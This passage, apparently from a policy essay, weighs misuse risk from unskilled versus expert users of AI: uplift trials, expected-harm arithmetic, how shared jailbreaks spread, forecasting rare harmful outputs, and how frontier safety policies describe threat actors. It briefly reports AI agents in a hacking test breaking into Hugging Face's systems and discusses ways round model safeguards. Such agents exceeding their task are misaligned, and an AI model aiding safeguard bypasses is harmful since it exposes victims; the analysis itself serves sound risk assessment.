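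Most people used the model to prepare for attacks, for example by writing malware. Only 54 of the 832 used it to move from one computer to another inside a network they had broken into, and they scored higher on average (56, against 47 for everyone). Guru and colleagues report that more low- and mid-skill people were using Claude during live attacks by the second half of the year. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher also rose from 33% to 56%, though they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

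The evidence suggests that novices gain most when a model can do the whole task and a failed attempt has no consequences for them, as with trying passwords on thousands of firewalls or making a fake picture of a classmate. Experts probably gain more than novices when the user has to notice that the model is wrong.

### Is a novice with an agent still a novice?

The ransomware seller apparently counts as a low-skill user without Claude, but can build tools with its help. AI agents, which carry out a series of steps by themselves, make the problem harder because a user may no longer have to understand the steps.

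Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* argues that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) describes its main cases. A lone activist attacked European political parties using stolen API keys. Criminals linked to the group ShinyHunters took more than 2,100 access codes from over 40 organisations' cloud accounts in about 34 hours, and AI agents "performed nearly all of the work". Two undergraduates in China ran an automated search for software flaws that found more than a dozen possible new ones in a month.

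Anthropic warns that these cases are not typical, and it is far from clear that any of the attackers were novices. The undergraduates' system had a lead agent that divided the work among others and kept a memory of earlier sessions. To set that up, they evidently had to be good at organising agents, even if they may have been inexperienced at finding software flaws.

Guru and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the banned accounts. The highest-scoring account belonged to a state espionage campaign but used about as many techniques as dozens of medium-risk accounts. Its operators stood out because they had built software that let Claude carry out most of an attack by itself. Guru and colleagues therefore expect the ability to organise agents to matter more than traditional hacking skill.

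That ability may not stay scarce for long, because people can share the software that runs agents just as they share adapters and jailbreaks. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported in November that attackers were increasingly moving from basic prompts to systems of several agents that work autonomously. A novice who downloaded such a system would need to know even less than the FortiGate attacker did. An uplift trial that gave participants only a chat window would not measure what they could do with a multi-agent system.

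"Novice" is still a clear term for what a person can do without AI, but it has become a much weaker guide to what they can do with it. Zhang's taxonomy partly allows for this, since a person can score low on knowledge of hacking and high on skill with AI.

The control group, which uses the internet without AI, is becoming less realistic. The headline of Woollacott's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* (2026) quotes Google's researchers, and if they are right, hardly any attackers still work with the internet alone. Active Site had to block AI tools on its devices and network to create its control group, and four of the group's 76 members still reported occasionally using AI to study.

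An internet-only control group can make a new model's marginal risk look much larger than it is. Suppose novices succeed 5% of the time with the internet, 15% with models already available, and 17% with the new one. The trial would measure an uplift of 12 percentage points, but releasing the new model would add only two.

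## When do many unskilled users outweigh a few experts?

An uplift trial measures how much a model helps one person with one task. A developer deciding whether to release the model also has to consider how many people will try the task, how often they will try, and how much damage each success will do. The basic method is to multiply these quantities for each class of threat actor:

expected harm = number of people × attempts per person × chance of success × damage per success

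Expected harm is an average over everything that might happen, so it can be high even when the most likely outcome is that nobody gets hurt.

Suppose 100,000 unskilled people each try ten times to make a humiliating fake picture of someone they know, and 30% of the attempts work, producing 300,000 fakes. Suppose also that 20 experts each make one attempt at something much worse, with a 20% chance of success, so that four succeed on average. The experts then do more harm in total only if each of their successes is more than 75,000 times as bad as one fake. Starting an epidemic is that much worse, but shutting down one company's network for a week probably isn't.

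Multiplying averages can underestimate the total if the most persistent people are also the most successful. Suppose half of the 100,000 make 18 attempts each and succeed 50% of the time, while the other half make two attempts each and succeed 10% of the time. The averages are still ten attempts and 30%, which multiply out to 300,000 fakes, but the group produces 460,000.

### What the release adds

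A release decision depends on marginal risk, so the analyst has to repeat the calculation using only the successes that the release adds. If free apps already let unskilled people succeed 29% of the time, a new model that raises this to 30% adds 10,000 fakes, not 300,000. If the same model raises the experts' chance from 10% to 20%, it adds two expert successes. The added harms are now equal if each expert success is only 5,000 times as bad as a fake.

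A release can also change how many people try. Suppose only 20,000 people had been using the older apps, twice each, with a 30% success rate. They would have made 12,000 fakes. If a free button in a popular app then raises the number of users to 100,000, and each tries ten times, the total rises by 288,000 to 300,000 fakes, although nobody's chance of success has changed. An uplift trial would miss this increase because its participants have already agreed to try. Similarly, Grok's image output rose about fourteenfold after Elon Musk publicised the feature.

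For experts, the change may be close to zero. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* applies this reasoning to dangerous information that is easy to discover. If the likely misusers are a few highly sophisticated people, they probably know it already or could work it out, so scientists can share it widely to help people with good intentions. Publishing the same information can be risky when the likely misusers are numerous and unsophisticated.

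### Estimates for real attackers

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Murray, Quarks and colleagues used the same four factors to model nine kinds of cyberattack. They assigned each attack to one of RAND's five attacker tiers, which range from an amateur who sends phishing emails to a leading state's espionage unit. They estimated each attack's risk without useful AI, then how AI would change each factor.

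Their most detailed example is a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business by a criminal team of about ten. The researchers divided the attack into steps and estimated the team's chance of completing each one, assuming the previous step had worked.

| Step | Most likely chance of success | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Break in through a public-facing system | 60% | 25–90% |
| Run malicious code | 50% | 20–90% |
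| Gain administrator rights | 70% | 25–90% |
| Map the network | 85% | 70–95% |
| Spread to other machines | 65% | 50–80% |
| Collect valuable data | 90% | 75–95% |
| Keep control of the malware | 90% | 80–100% |
| Send the data out | 85% | 70–90% |
| Disrupt the victim's systems | 80% | 60–90% |

Most of the nine steps look easy individually, but multiplying the most likely values for each step's chance of success gives only about a 6% chance of completing them all. Murray and colleagues estimated that ten such teams were active and that each made about 200 attempts a year, which gives roughly 130 successful attacks a year in total. They assumed that about three in ten victims would pay.

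The method needs a lot of guesswork, as the estimate of ten teams shows. Murray and colleagues assumed that about 700 individuals and groups rented ransomware from its makers. They guessed that 200 of these were teams of the right size, that 80 of those attacked businesses of the right size, and that 32 of those both stole and encrypted data. About 29% of ransomware attackers get in by exploiting a software flaw, and applying that share to the 32 teams left ten. The plausible range was 1 to 40 teams, each making 75 to 500 attempts a year, so the total could be anywhere from 75 to 20,000 attempts a year.

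Nine cybersecurity experts then estimated how AI would change the ransomware figures. They made their estimates separately, discussed them, and revised them. Murray and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat this for the other eight attacks, so they used a language model to simulate five experts. On the ransomware attack, where they tried both methods, the human experts estimated a much larger increase in risk than the simulated ones did, sometimes more than ten times as large.

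Amateur phishing had the largest increase in risk from the AI of autumn 2025, because models could already write personalised emails and gather information about the recipients. That supports paying attention to low-skill users, but Murray and colleagues found no general pattern of AI helping unskilled attackers more than skilled ones. No single one of the four factors accounted for most of the increase across the nine attacks. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions.

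Barriers other than skill also kept some people out. In the experts' discussion of ransomware, some said that getting accepted was the hardest part of joining a group. LockBit, for example, had asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. A model that writes perfect code does not give a newcomer the deposit or a criminal reputation.

### Long attacks favour experts

A small advantage at each step matters more when an attack has more steps. Suppose an unskilled person in the invented groups has a 30% chance of completing each step and an expert has a 90% chance. The unskilled group still makes a million attempts in total, and the experts still make 20.

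| Steps in the attack | Successes by 100,000 unskilled people | Successes by 20 experts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300,000 | 18 |
| 3 | 27,000 | 15 |
| 5 | 2,430 | 12 |
| 10 | 6 | 7 |

With ten steps, the 20 experts succeed slightly more often than the 100,000 unskilled people put together.

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, built a more general model of this kind for biological attacks. They assumed that powerful actors are much rarer than weak ones but more likely to complete each step. Under these assumptions, an attack that occurred would probably have come from a powerful actor, but weak actors could quickly become the more likely source as the number of steps fell. In a reply, Montague (2023) considers the case where one step is much harder than the rest, which would again make large, well-resourced programmes the main concern.

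The table treats every attempt as independent, which overstates the unskilled group's chance of success. Someone who fails because they don't understand sterile technique will probably fail for the same reason the next nine times. Ten attempts at guessing a password or generating an image are much closer to independent.

Whether many unskilled users outweigh a few experts depends on how many steps the user has to complete, and a ready-made tool can reduce that number. With a nudification app, for example, the user only has to upload a photograph. AI agents could also reduce the steps needed for hacking. An assessor therefore can't permanently classify a harm as one that only experts can cause, because somebody may later build a tool that does the difficult steps.

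### What sharing does to the numbers

Murray and colleagues assumed that attackers had full access to a model's dangerous abilities. They suggest adding a factor for the chance that a person can get past the safeguards. For unskilled people, that chance depends on whether they share the methods they find.

Suppose each of 100,000 people has a 1 in 100,000 chance of discovering a way around a model's safeguards. If nobody shares, the expected number of people who have the bypass is one. Now suppose that anyone who finds it tells everyone else. The chance that at least one person finds it is

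1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000 ≈ 0.63

and if somebody does, all 100,000 people have it. The expected number is therefore about 63,000. That number is only an average, since in this example either everyone gets the bypass or nobody does.

Sharing within smaller groups has a similar but smaller effect. If the 100,000 people are split into separate groups that share only among their own members, the expected number rises almost in proportion to group size until the groups become very large.

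| People in each sharing group | Expected number who have the bypass |
|---|---|
| 1 (nobody shares) | 1 |
| 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 995 |
| 10,000 | about 9,500 |
| 100,000 | about 63,000 |

An average member has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting past the safeguards alone and a 63% chance as part of the largest group. A group that shares what it finds is therefore closer in ability to its best member than to its average one. If one member is a specialist with an even chance of finding a bypass, the group has at least an even chance. An assessor who tests a model with one typical unskilled person working alone could badly underestimate what such people will be able to do as a group.

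Sharing is never this complete, because a jailbreak can take weeks to spread. If a developer blocks it when only 1% of the group has heard of it, the expected number falls from 63,000 to about 630. But people also keep looking, and if the group gets a second chance as good as the first, the probability that somebody has found a bypass rises from 63% to 86%.

Some methods are also easier to share than others, and sharing adds most to misuse when the whole method fits in a file. A prompt or an adapter works as well for the thousandth person as for the first, and Storm-2139's customers could use a bypass they did not understand. The educators on 4chan taught people to train models, but that took time for both teachers and learners. Judgement is even harder to pass on, as the FortiGate attack showed.

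### Failures too rare to show up in a test

A large number of attempts can also reveal failures that a developer never saw. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that developers typically test a model with hundreds or thousands of queries, while users of deployed models send billions a day. A query that almost always produces a refusal may occasionally produce a harmful answer, because the model's replies vary between attempts.

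Jones and colleagues call the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability. If *n* queries have elicitation probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

If each attempt has the same independent probability p of finding a bypass, the chance that a group making n attempts finds at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Suppose every query has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer. A developer who tries 1,000 queries has a 0.1% chance of seeing one. After a million queries from users, the chance is 63%, and after ten million it is nearly 100%.

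Real queries vary in effectiveness, and the most effective ones account for much of the risk. Jones and colleagues wanted to use a small set of queries to predict how effective the best query in a large set would be. They had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, then calculated how likely each query was to make several Claude models give a particular harmful answer. They took the ten highest probabilities from each small sample and converted each probability *p* to −log(−log *p*). The highest values rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries, so they extended the line to predict the result for a larger set.

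Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the risk from 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across all tests of the most effective query, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that used the whole sample. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they make a model look safer than it is.

A factor of ten is still a wide margin, and Jones and colleagues tested predictions for sets of queries at most a thousand times larger than the sample. They also drew the sample and the larger set from the same source, but people change their queries when they see what works and copy one another. Forecasts based on the queries of people working alone would probably be too low once a jailbreak began to spread.

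How much a rare failure matters depends on the harm. One extra fake in a million attempts adds almost nothing to a total of 300,000, but a single correct answer about a dangerous substance could matter a great deal, because whoever gets it can share it even if the query never works again. A developer who cares only about catastrophes therefore still has reason to count unskilled users, although those users would have to do more than read the answer to cause a catastrophe.

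### How much should a catastrophe count?

The most serious objection to this arithmetic is that a few very rare disasters can outweigh everything else. In the invented example, the 20 experts had four successes. If one expert success in a thousand kills a million people, the expected toll of those four is 4,000 deaths, or one for every 75 fakes, and most people would surely think the experts the greater danger. If only one success in a million is that deadly, the expected toll is four deaths, or one for every 75,000 fakes, and the answer is much less obvious. Nobody could tell from experience which of these probabilities was right.

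*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) cites estimates that chemical and biological terrorist attacks with ten times as many deaths have been only about three times rarer. If that pattern held at every scale, the deadliest attacks would contribute most of the expected deaths. A given attack would have a 0.000014 probability of killing more than five billion people, which at one attack a year would alone add about 70,000 expected deaths annually. The paper calls this extrapolation naive, and no such attack has come anywhere near that scale.

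Murray and colleagues face a milder form of the same problem. They expect some rare cyberattacks to be extremely costly, which experts find hard to account for when estimating average damage. They suggest estimating those cases separately, and note that a decision-maker may prefer to know the chance that harm will exceed a certain level rather than a single expected figure.

Focusing on the damage experts could do can also easily exaggerate the danger they pose. *Dual-Use Research and Technological Diffusion* (2011) argues that discussions of biosecurity dwell on the consequences of misuse and neglect its likelihood. It suggests that "low tech" methods may be especially attractive to bioterrorists, and cites interviews about the laboratory synthesis of poliovirus, which even virologists who knew the system found very hard to repeat. A severe outcome can justify a lot of attention even if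 it is unlikely, but assessors still need to estimate its probability.

Estimates of personal harm are also unreliable. Murray and colleagues measured all damage in dollars for simplicity, though they acknowledged that cyberattacks can also cause psychological, reputational and physical harm. In dollars, a fake picture that drives a girl out of her school might count for almost nothing. A different unit would give it more weight, but whatever the unit, assessors would still have to judge how many such pictures are as bad as one death.

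How to weigh many lesser harms against an unlikely catastrophe is a moral choice, and people who agree on every number can disagree about it. One person may be willing to add up harms of any size. Another may think that no number of humiliating pictures could outweigh a million deaths, but still object to ignoring 300,000 victims because of a disaster that will probably never happen. An assessor would therefore do better to report the two kinds of harm separately before combining them, so that anyone who disagrees with the weighting can see what went into it.

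### If mass destruction became easy

The choice between focusing on many unskilled people and focusing on a few dangerous experts would largely disappear if unskilled people could cause catastrophes themselves. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that physicists had discovered a way to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. In this scenario, no government could keep the method secret for long or remove the materials from everyday life. He argues that hundreds of people would probably each destroy at least one city.

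The few people who would want to destroy civilisation would be enough to do it if they had the means. Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would act in ways that destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly for it. Their motives might include ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion or curiosity. If one person in ten million belonged to this group (an invented figure), a world of eight billion people would contain 800 of them. Nearly all such people currently lack the means to destroy civilisation.

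A technology that does more damage per use can threaten civilisation even if it is harder to use. Bostrom compares two cases in which five semi-skilled people must work for a year. If they produce one small, bulky nuclear device, most cities would probably survive, but if they produce a biological agent that can kill billions after a single release, one successful team is enough to threaten civilisation. In the expected-harm formula, harm can be high either because very many people can cause moderate damage or because a few can cause extreme damage.

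In a world like this, an assessor who starts with the least skilled person and one who starts with the worst possible harm would examine the same case. Bostrom leaves open whether any technology will create such a world. Active Site's laboratory trial suggests that the models of mid-2025 had not created one in biology.

*How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that most of the risk comes from people and groups with few resources. The author accepts that bioterrorism has been extremely rare, but attributes this mainly to the limits of technology and thinks AI could make biological weapons far more accessible. Cassidy Nelson and Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the American agency that counters weapons of mass destruction, are more sceptical. In a passage quoted in almauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*,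 they complain that AI companies and others concentrate on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and leave states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined".

Their complaint doesn't count against the proposal, even though a lone attacker without much support sounds like its baseline user. The lone virus terrorist wants to kill a great many people, which is an extremely rare aim, and still has to do difficult laboratory work. The teenager with the image editor has a common motive and almost no work to do, so a company could test thoroughly for the terrorist and still learn nothing about the teenager.

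## Do safeguards built against experts and states also cover the unskilled?

Companies that worry about a lone virus terrorist usually describe that person in a frontier safety policy, which explains what dangerous abilities would lead an AI developer to add safeguards or withhold a model. Zhang surveyed the twelve developers that had published such policies by April 2026 and copied out every phrase describing a threat actor who might misuse AI for hacking or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cohere, Naver, Nvidia and xAI described no threat actor for either kind of misuse. The table shows the other eight developers. Its weapons entries for Anthropic and Google come from newer versions of their policies, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

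| Developer | Weapons | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone who is not an expert in the subject | Someone with undergraduate-level knowledge of hacking |
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree; a well-resourced team | Nobody |
| G42 | Someone with only introductory experience of biology | "Even a determined actor" |
| Google | Actors with low to medium resources | States with ample resources, which might want to steal the model |
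| Magic | A non-expert or an expert | A talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing; an expert |
| Meta | Small cells with low or moderate skill; a well-resourced group with high skill | Expert teams, but only as a yardstick for the model |
| Microsoft | Someone with a scientific or technical education; an expert with a PhD | A low-skilled actor; a well-resourced expert |
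| OpenAI | A novice with a basic technical background; an expert; terrorists | Professional hackers; people acting alone |

In the weapons column, all eight developers mention someone below expert level, although Google classifies actors by resources, and Microsoft's least capable example has a scientific or technical education. The complaint that safety policies consider only experts, terrorists and states does not fit these entries. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the lower "High" threshold, and needs robust safeguards before release, if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches the "Critical" threshold if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or if it can work with laboratory equipment to make a biological threat without human help. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities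 in biology* also mentions both people with minimal expertise and highly skilled actors.

The complaint fits hacking better, since only Microsoft mentions low-skilled hackers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, has three tiers for hacking. The middle tier covers a model that gives substantial help to "small organizations", a term that could include a criminal gang but probably not a teenager.

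Even the novices in these policies know more than our teenager. OpenAI's novice has "a basic relevant technical background", and Anthropic's might have a degree in science or engineering. That is very little training for making a biological weapon but far more than anyone needs to use an image editor.

Zhang objects that most of the descriptions are too vague to test against. Magic specifies its student's education, deadline and budget, while other companies write "low skill" or "well-resourced" without defining either. How the actor is described can change a test's result. Testers often count a model as able to do a task if it succeeds in at least one of several attempts, and Zhang asks whether five attempts or 100 would better represent a given actor. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10% with five attempts and 87% with 100. Even if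 each unskilled actor makes only five attempts, 20 of them sharing what works on a forum make 100 attempts between them.

Zhang also points out that major open-weight developers, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, have mostly not published such descriptions. They can't monitor or block anyone after release, so their assumptions about users matter most.

The policies also change quickly. According to its change log, Anthropic (2026) added a threshold in March 2025 for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. The July 2026 version instead describes a team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, that could use the model in place of one of perhaps a few hundred top specialists. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework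 because its models were approaching or reaching the highest thresholds.

### Harms below the threshold

These policies cover only very severe harm, so even those that mention novices leave out a teenager whose misuse would do less damage. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, for example, considers both high-skill and low-skill actors, but only as possible causes of a catastrophe.

| Policy | Harm it covers | What the company relies on for other harms |
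|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Existential threats, destabilisation of global systems and similar harms | Its usage policy and research on AI's effects on society |
| Google | "Severe" harm, and lesser "significant" harm for some risks | Its other responsibility and safety practices |
| Meta | Catastrophes from hacking, chemical and biological weapons, or loss of control over AI | Its wider AI governance |
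| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Its wider safety measures |

OpenAI's newer framework has a much lower bar. Its definition of severe harm includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. Even this would exclude the sexualised images Grok made, because they came from many separate requests, which people wouldn't normally call a single incident, and because humiliation is not a property loss. Yet if the Center for Countering Digital Hate was right that Grok made three million of these images in eleven days, an average harm of about $333 per image would come to $1 billion.

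OpenAI decides which risks to track by asking whether they are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A fake nude of a classmate clearly fails only the test of severity, which it could never pass under OpenAI's definition. It is plausible, testers can easily measure whether a model will make one, and the victim can't undo it once it has spread. Whether it is new is debatable. OpenAI counts an outcome as new if the same actor could not have achieved it at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021, and few teenagers could then have made a convincing fake for free in a minute. But by 2020 people were already using a Telegram bot to make altered sexual images.

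Of the risks these policies cover, manipulation is the closest to personal harm. Google has an exploratory threshold for models that can substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and OpenAI lists election interference and influence operations. Both cover large-scale effects, so a boy who uses a chatbot to pressure one girl into sending him a photograph would fall outside them.

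OpenAI sensibly justifies its high bar by saying that the worst risks should get attention in proportion to their size, and it says its other safety measures deal with many lesser harms. But the difference in treatment matters before a release. If a model crosses a High threshold for weapons or hacking, OpenAI has committed to showing that its safeguards are sufficient before releasing it. A usage policy mainly lists what customers may not do, and a company can enforce it only once they have started using the product. Meta requires a risk review for every new launch, which could catch a problem with sexual images, but its framework sets no threshold for them.

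The Grok case shows how different the two kinds of harm can be. The xAI policy in Zhang's survey is dated 31 December 2025, the day Musk shared his bikini picture and use of Grok's image editing surged.

### The argument from strength

A developer might reply that leaving out the teenager does little harm, because anything that stops a capable attacker will also stop a weak one. This argument from strength has four premises:

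1. The weak attacker and the capable one want the same thing from the system.
2. They have to get past the same safeguard.
3. Any method available to the weak attacker is also available to the capable one.
4. The safeguard defeats every method available to the capable attacker.

If all four premises are true, a safeguard that stops the capable attacker must also stop the weak one. By the third premise, the capable attacker can use every method the weak one can, so if none of the capable attacker's methods work, none of the weak attacker's can either. A safeguard that stops the weak attacker may not stop the capable one, so a developer with limited time would do better to plan for the capable attacker.

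#### Where it holds

The argument works best when everyone is asking the same hosted model for the same dangerous information. For biological weapons, Anthropic recommends restrictions that people with a basic technical background would find hard to get around reliably with jailbreaks. It recommends a higher standard against well-resourced teams, under which even they would be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably. A model that met the higher standard for a given kind of request would also meet the lower one. Similarly, a jailbreak that a professional tester finds and the company blocks will also fail for anyone who copies it from a forum.

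*Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes tests that used jailbreaks to request forbidden help with hacking. OpenAI's new model, Astra, refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These refusals apply equally to an expert who writes a jailbreak and a novice who copies it.

They still don't satisfy the fourth premise. If someone tried ten jailbreaks and each had an independent 8.5% chance of working, at least one would work 59% of the time. With the earlier model, the figure would be over 99%. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also uses separate classifiers to detect abuse, so the chance of getting useful help should be lower. The improvement would protect against both novices and experts but would not completely stop either.

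The argument also applies to some capability tests. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best supporting software available, to find out how much a capable adversary could get from it. If the model can't do a task under those conditions, an unskilled person using the ordinary version is unlikely to succeed. But OpenAI treats the results as a lower limit on what the model can do, because people may later find better ways to use it. The altered versions of Wan, the open-weight video model, showed how much later improvements can matter once anyone can retrain a model.

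#### Where it fails

The first premise is false when skilled and unskilled attackers want different things. A filter that blocks questions about growing viruses won't block a request for a fake nude image of a classmate. Astra's better record of refusing hacking requests doesn't show whether it would help a swatter find someone's address.

The second premise fails when an ordinary product feature causes the harm, as with the image editing in xAI's Grok. Safeguards against weapons requests, however strong, would not have stopped people from using Grok to put women in bikinis.

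Two attackers may also meet different safeguards in the same product. OpenAI refuses a wider range of risky hacking requests from accounts it considers higher risk. That makes sense for persistent offenders, but a teenager with a new account would probably get the ordinary limits. Anthropic exempts some trusted users from its filters. If somebody stole an exempt customer's API key and sold access to it, as the Storm-2139 network did with ordinary keys, an unskilled buyer might get the exemption too.

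The difference between the two kinds of attacker matters most for protecting a model's weights from theft. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares policies from the same twelve companies, lists weight security separately from the safeguards on a model's use. Anthropic's plans for weight security included requiring several people to approve access to the weights, planting fake weights as bait and checking its offices for surveillance devices. These measures don't affect a teenager who uses the product through its website.

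Google makes a similar distinction for weapons. It expects actors with low to medium resources to gain the most help from a dangerous model, but thinks they are unlikely to pose a substantial threat of theft at RAND's third tier (cybercrime syndicates and insiders). It therefore recommends less protection against theft than it might if those who gained most were also the most capable of stealing the model.

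Weight security can still protect against unskilled users indirectly. If a spy agency stole an image model and kept it secret, unskilled users would gain nothing, but if a careless employee leaked it, somebody could soon turn it into a free app. Preventing ordinary leaks may therefore do more to limit unskilled misuse than keeping out the most sophisticated spies. Weight security is irrelevant once the developer has published the weights.

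The third premise is more plausible, but attackers can use more than technical skill. The teenager and the abusive partner know their victims, while a professional tester would have to invent personal details and might not think of the right ones. Unskilled people can also outnumber professional testers by thousands to one, so together they may find by chance a method that the testers missed.

A safeguard may be worth having even when the fourth premise is false. Suppose a filter stops 95% of unskilled users but only 5% of experts. A developer who judged it only by its effect on experts would probably reject it, although it would prevent nearly all the harm that unskilled users could do with the model. The argument from strength is that a safeguard good enough for experts is good enough for everyone, which is no reason to discard safeguards that work only against the unskilled.

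The same reasoning also fails for uplift, because a model that adds nothing to what an expert can do may still help a novice a great deal, as with the photo editor and the teenager. OpenAI accounts for this in its tiers for weapons, placing models that give experts minor help in the lowest tier and models that give novices meaningful help in the next tier up.

### The case for starting with experts

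The best reason to start with experts is that some harms only they can attempt are enormous. OpenAI warns that a new biological agent as dangerous as the worst known ones could kill millions of people, and that society would have few defences against it. Anthropic is concerned about weapons that could do as much harm as COVID-19 or more. Damage on that scale can make up most of the expected harm even if very few people could cause it.

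This concern already applies to existing models. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. This does not show that the model was dangerous, but a company can reasonably worry when it cannot establish that a model is safe in this respect.

The evidence on hacking is more direct. In September, OpenAI rated Astra Critical, the first of its models to receive that rating. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also used several flaws it found in a well-protected operating system to gain full control from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards.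 A professional team with unrestricted access to a model like this could attack the kind of well-defended networks that the FortiGate attacker gave up on.

Capable actors have also misused AI in practice. The operators of the state espionage campaign in Guru and colleagues' study already knew how to hack. They were dangerous because they could use Claude to automate their attacks, which a test of novice uplift would have missed.

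Experts may deserve attention because of unskilled users too, since stopping one toolmaker could stop thousands of customers.

There is also a practical argument for securing model weights first. A company can't retrieve weights once a state has stolen them, but it can change a product feature quickly after release. X, for example, began restricting Grok's image editing little more than a week after use surged. On this argument, a developer that has to postpone something should postpone the problem it can fix later.

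#### What this leaves unanswered

These arguments show that expert misuse needs a demanding assessment of its own, but not that such an assessment would also find the problems caused by unskilled users.

The argument about toolmakers is convincing, but it applies mostly to hobbyists and app businesses, not to spies or terrorists. A developer trying to stop these hobbyists and businesses would ask how easily someone could retrain its model on sexual images or resell access to it, which it probably wouldn't ask if it were thinking only about a state weapons programme.

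Being able to fix a feature quickly also reassures the company more than the victims. X could not make people forget what they had seen by restricting Grok. Trying the feature on one photograph before launch would have exposed the problem and barely delayed work on weight security.

Fixing the problem might take longer than finding it, and stronger safeguards have drawbacks. OpenAI expected Astra's protections to interrupt some legitimate work, including tasks that did not appear related to security. Limits on editing photographs of people would also frustrate some users with harmless requests. But the two safeguards would mostly affect different people doing different things, so accepting the disruption from one does not settle whether the disruption from the other is worthwhile.

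### One baseline for each kind of harm

A developer can use different baselines for different harms. Anthropic already considers different actors for known and new biological weapons, and developers could extend this approach to personal harms. For each harm, an assessor would start with the least capable person who could plausibly cause it using the system and any ready-made tools available. To help decide whether that person needs a separate test, the assessor would then consider whether safeguards built against experts and states already cover them.

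| Harm | Possible baseline | Would safeguards against more capable actors also work? |
|---|---|---|
| A fake sexual image | Someone with a free account and one photograph | Often not, because an ordinary feature may be enough |
| Harassment or swatting | Someone who knows about the victim but can't program | Often not, because each request may look innocent |
| Break-ins at poorly secured organisations | One person with an AI agent and shared tools | Partly, if the person depends on a hosted model |
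| A known biological weapon | Someone with a science degree and several months | Mostly, if everyone needs the same help from the same model |
| A new biological weapon | A well-funded team with specialist training | This team is already highly capable |
| Theft of model weights | An opportunistic thief or careless insider | Mostly, because they attack the same systems |

For the last row, a developer could reasonably start by testing against a much stronger attacker, since defences that keep out a professional team would usually keep out an amateur too. For the first row, the developer would have to test the product as the teenager would use it. Zhang's six attributes could make these descriptions more precise, but an assessor would have to add what the person knows about the victim and how many others might do the same.

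Google took a small step in this direction in April 2026, when it added a lower threshold for weapons that could do significant but not severe harm and said it would apply its safeguards in proportion. The new threshold still concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, but it shows that a company can set a threshold for lesser harms without applying to every risk the full safeguards it reserves for catastrophes.

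Using several baselines also creates problems. Somebody has to decide which harms to list, and a harm nobody thinks of will have no baseline. Some harms don't involve a malicious user. In the incident that led OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards, AI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing company. A list of threat actors would be the wrong tool for finding that kind of failure.

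Baselines can also go out of date. Google reassesses later versions of a model when their abilities have improved enough to undermine its earlier judgement. A developer using several baselines would have to watch for new tools that others build, even if its own model had not changed.

A supporter of the original proposal might object that this abandons the proposal's main point, that the unskilled user should come first. A company could write a baseline for every harm, spend its whole budget on the last two rows of the table and never get to the first. The simplest way to prevent that is to do the quickest tests first. Checking what a free account will do with one photograph takes minutes, while the laboratory trial with novices took eight weeks.

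## Do bans and takedowns deter low-skill users?

The case for starting with the least skilled user assumes that obstacles such as bans and takedowns will make many unskilled people give up instead of switching to another site. Laws, closures and police raids introduced after people had started using a tool are a good test of this assumption, because researchers could count activity before and after.

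### A new law and a closed site

In spring 2025, two events a week apart might have discouraged people from sharing sexual deepfakes. On 28 April the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-generated ones. The president had already indicated he would sign it. On 5 May the deepfake site MrDeepFakes shut down, and its operators said a critical service provider had withdrawn permanently.

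In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) examined what happened on three other sites between November 2024 and September 2025. One was 4chan's board for adult requests. The researchers call the other two Website A and Website B to avoid sending them visitors.

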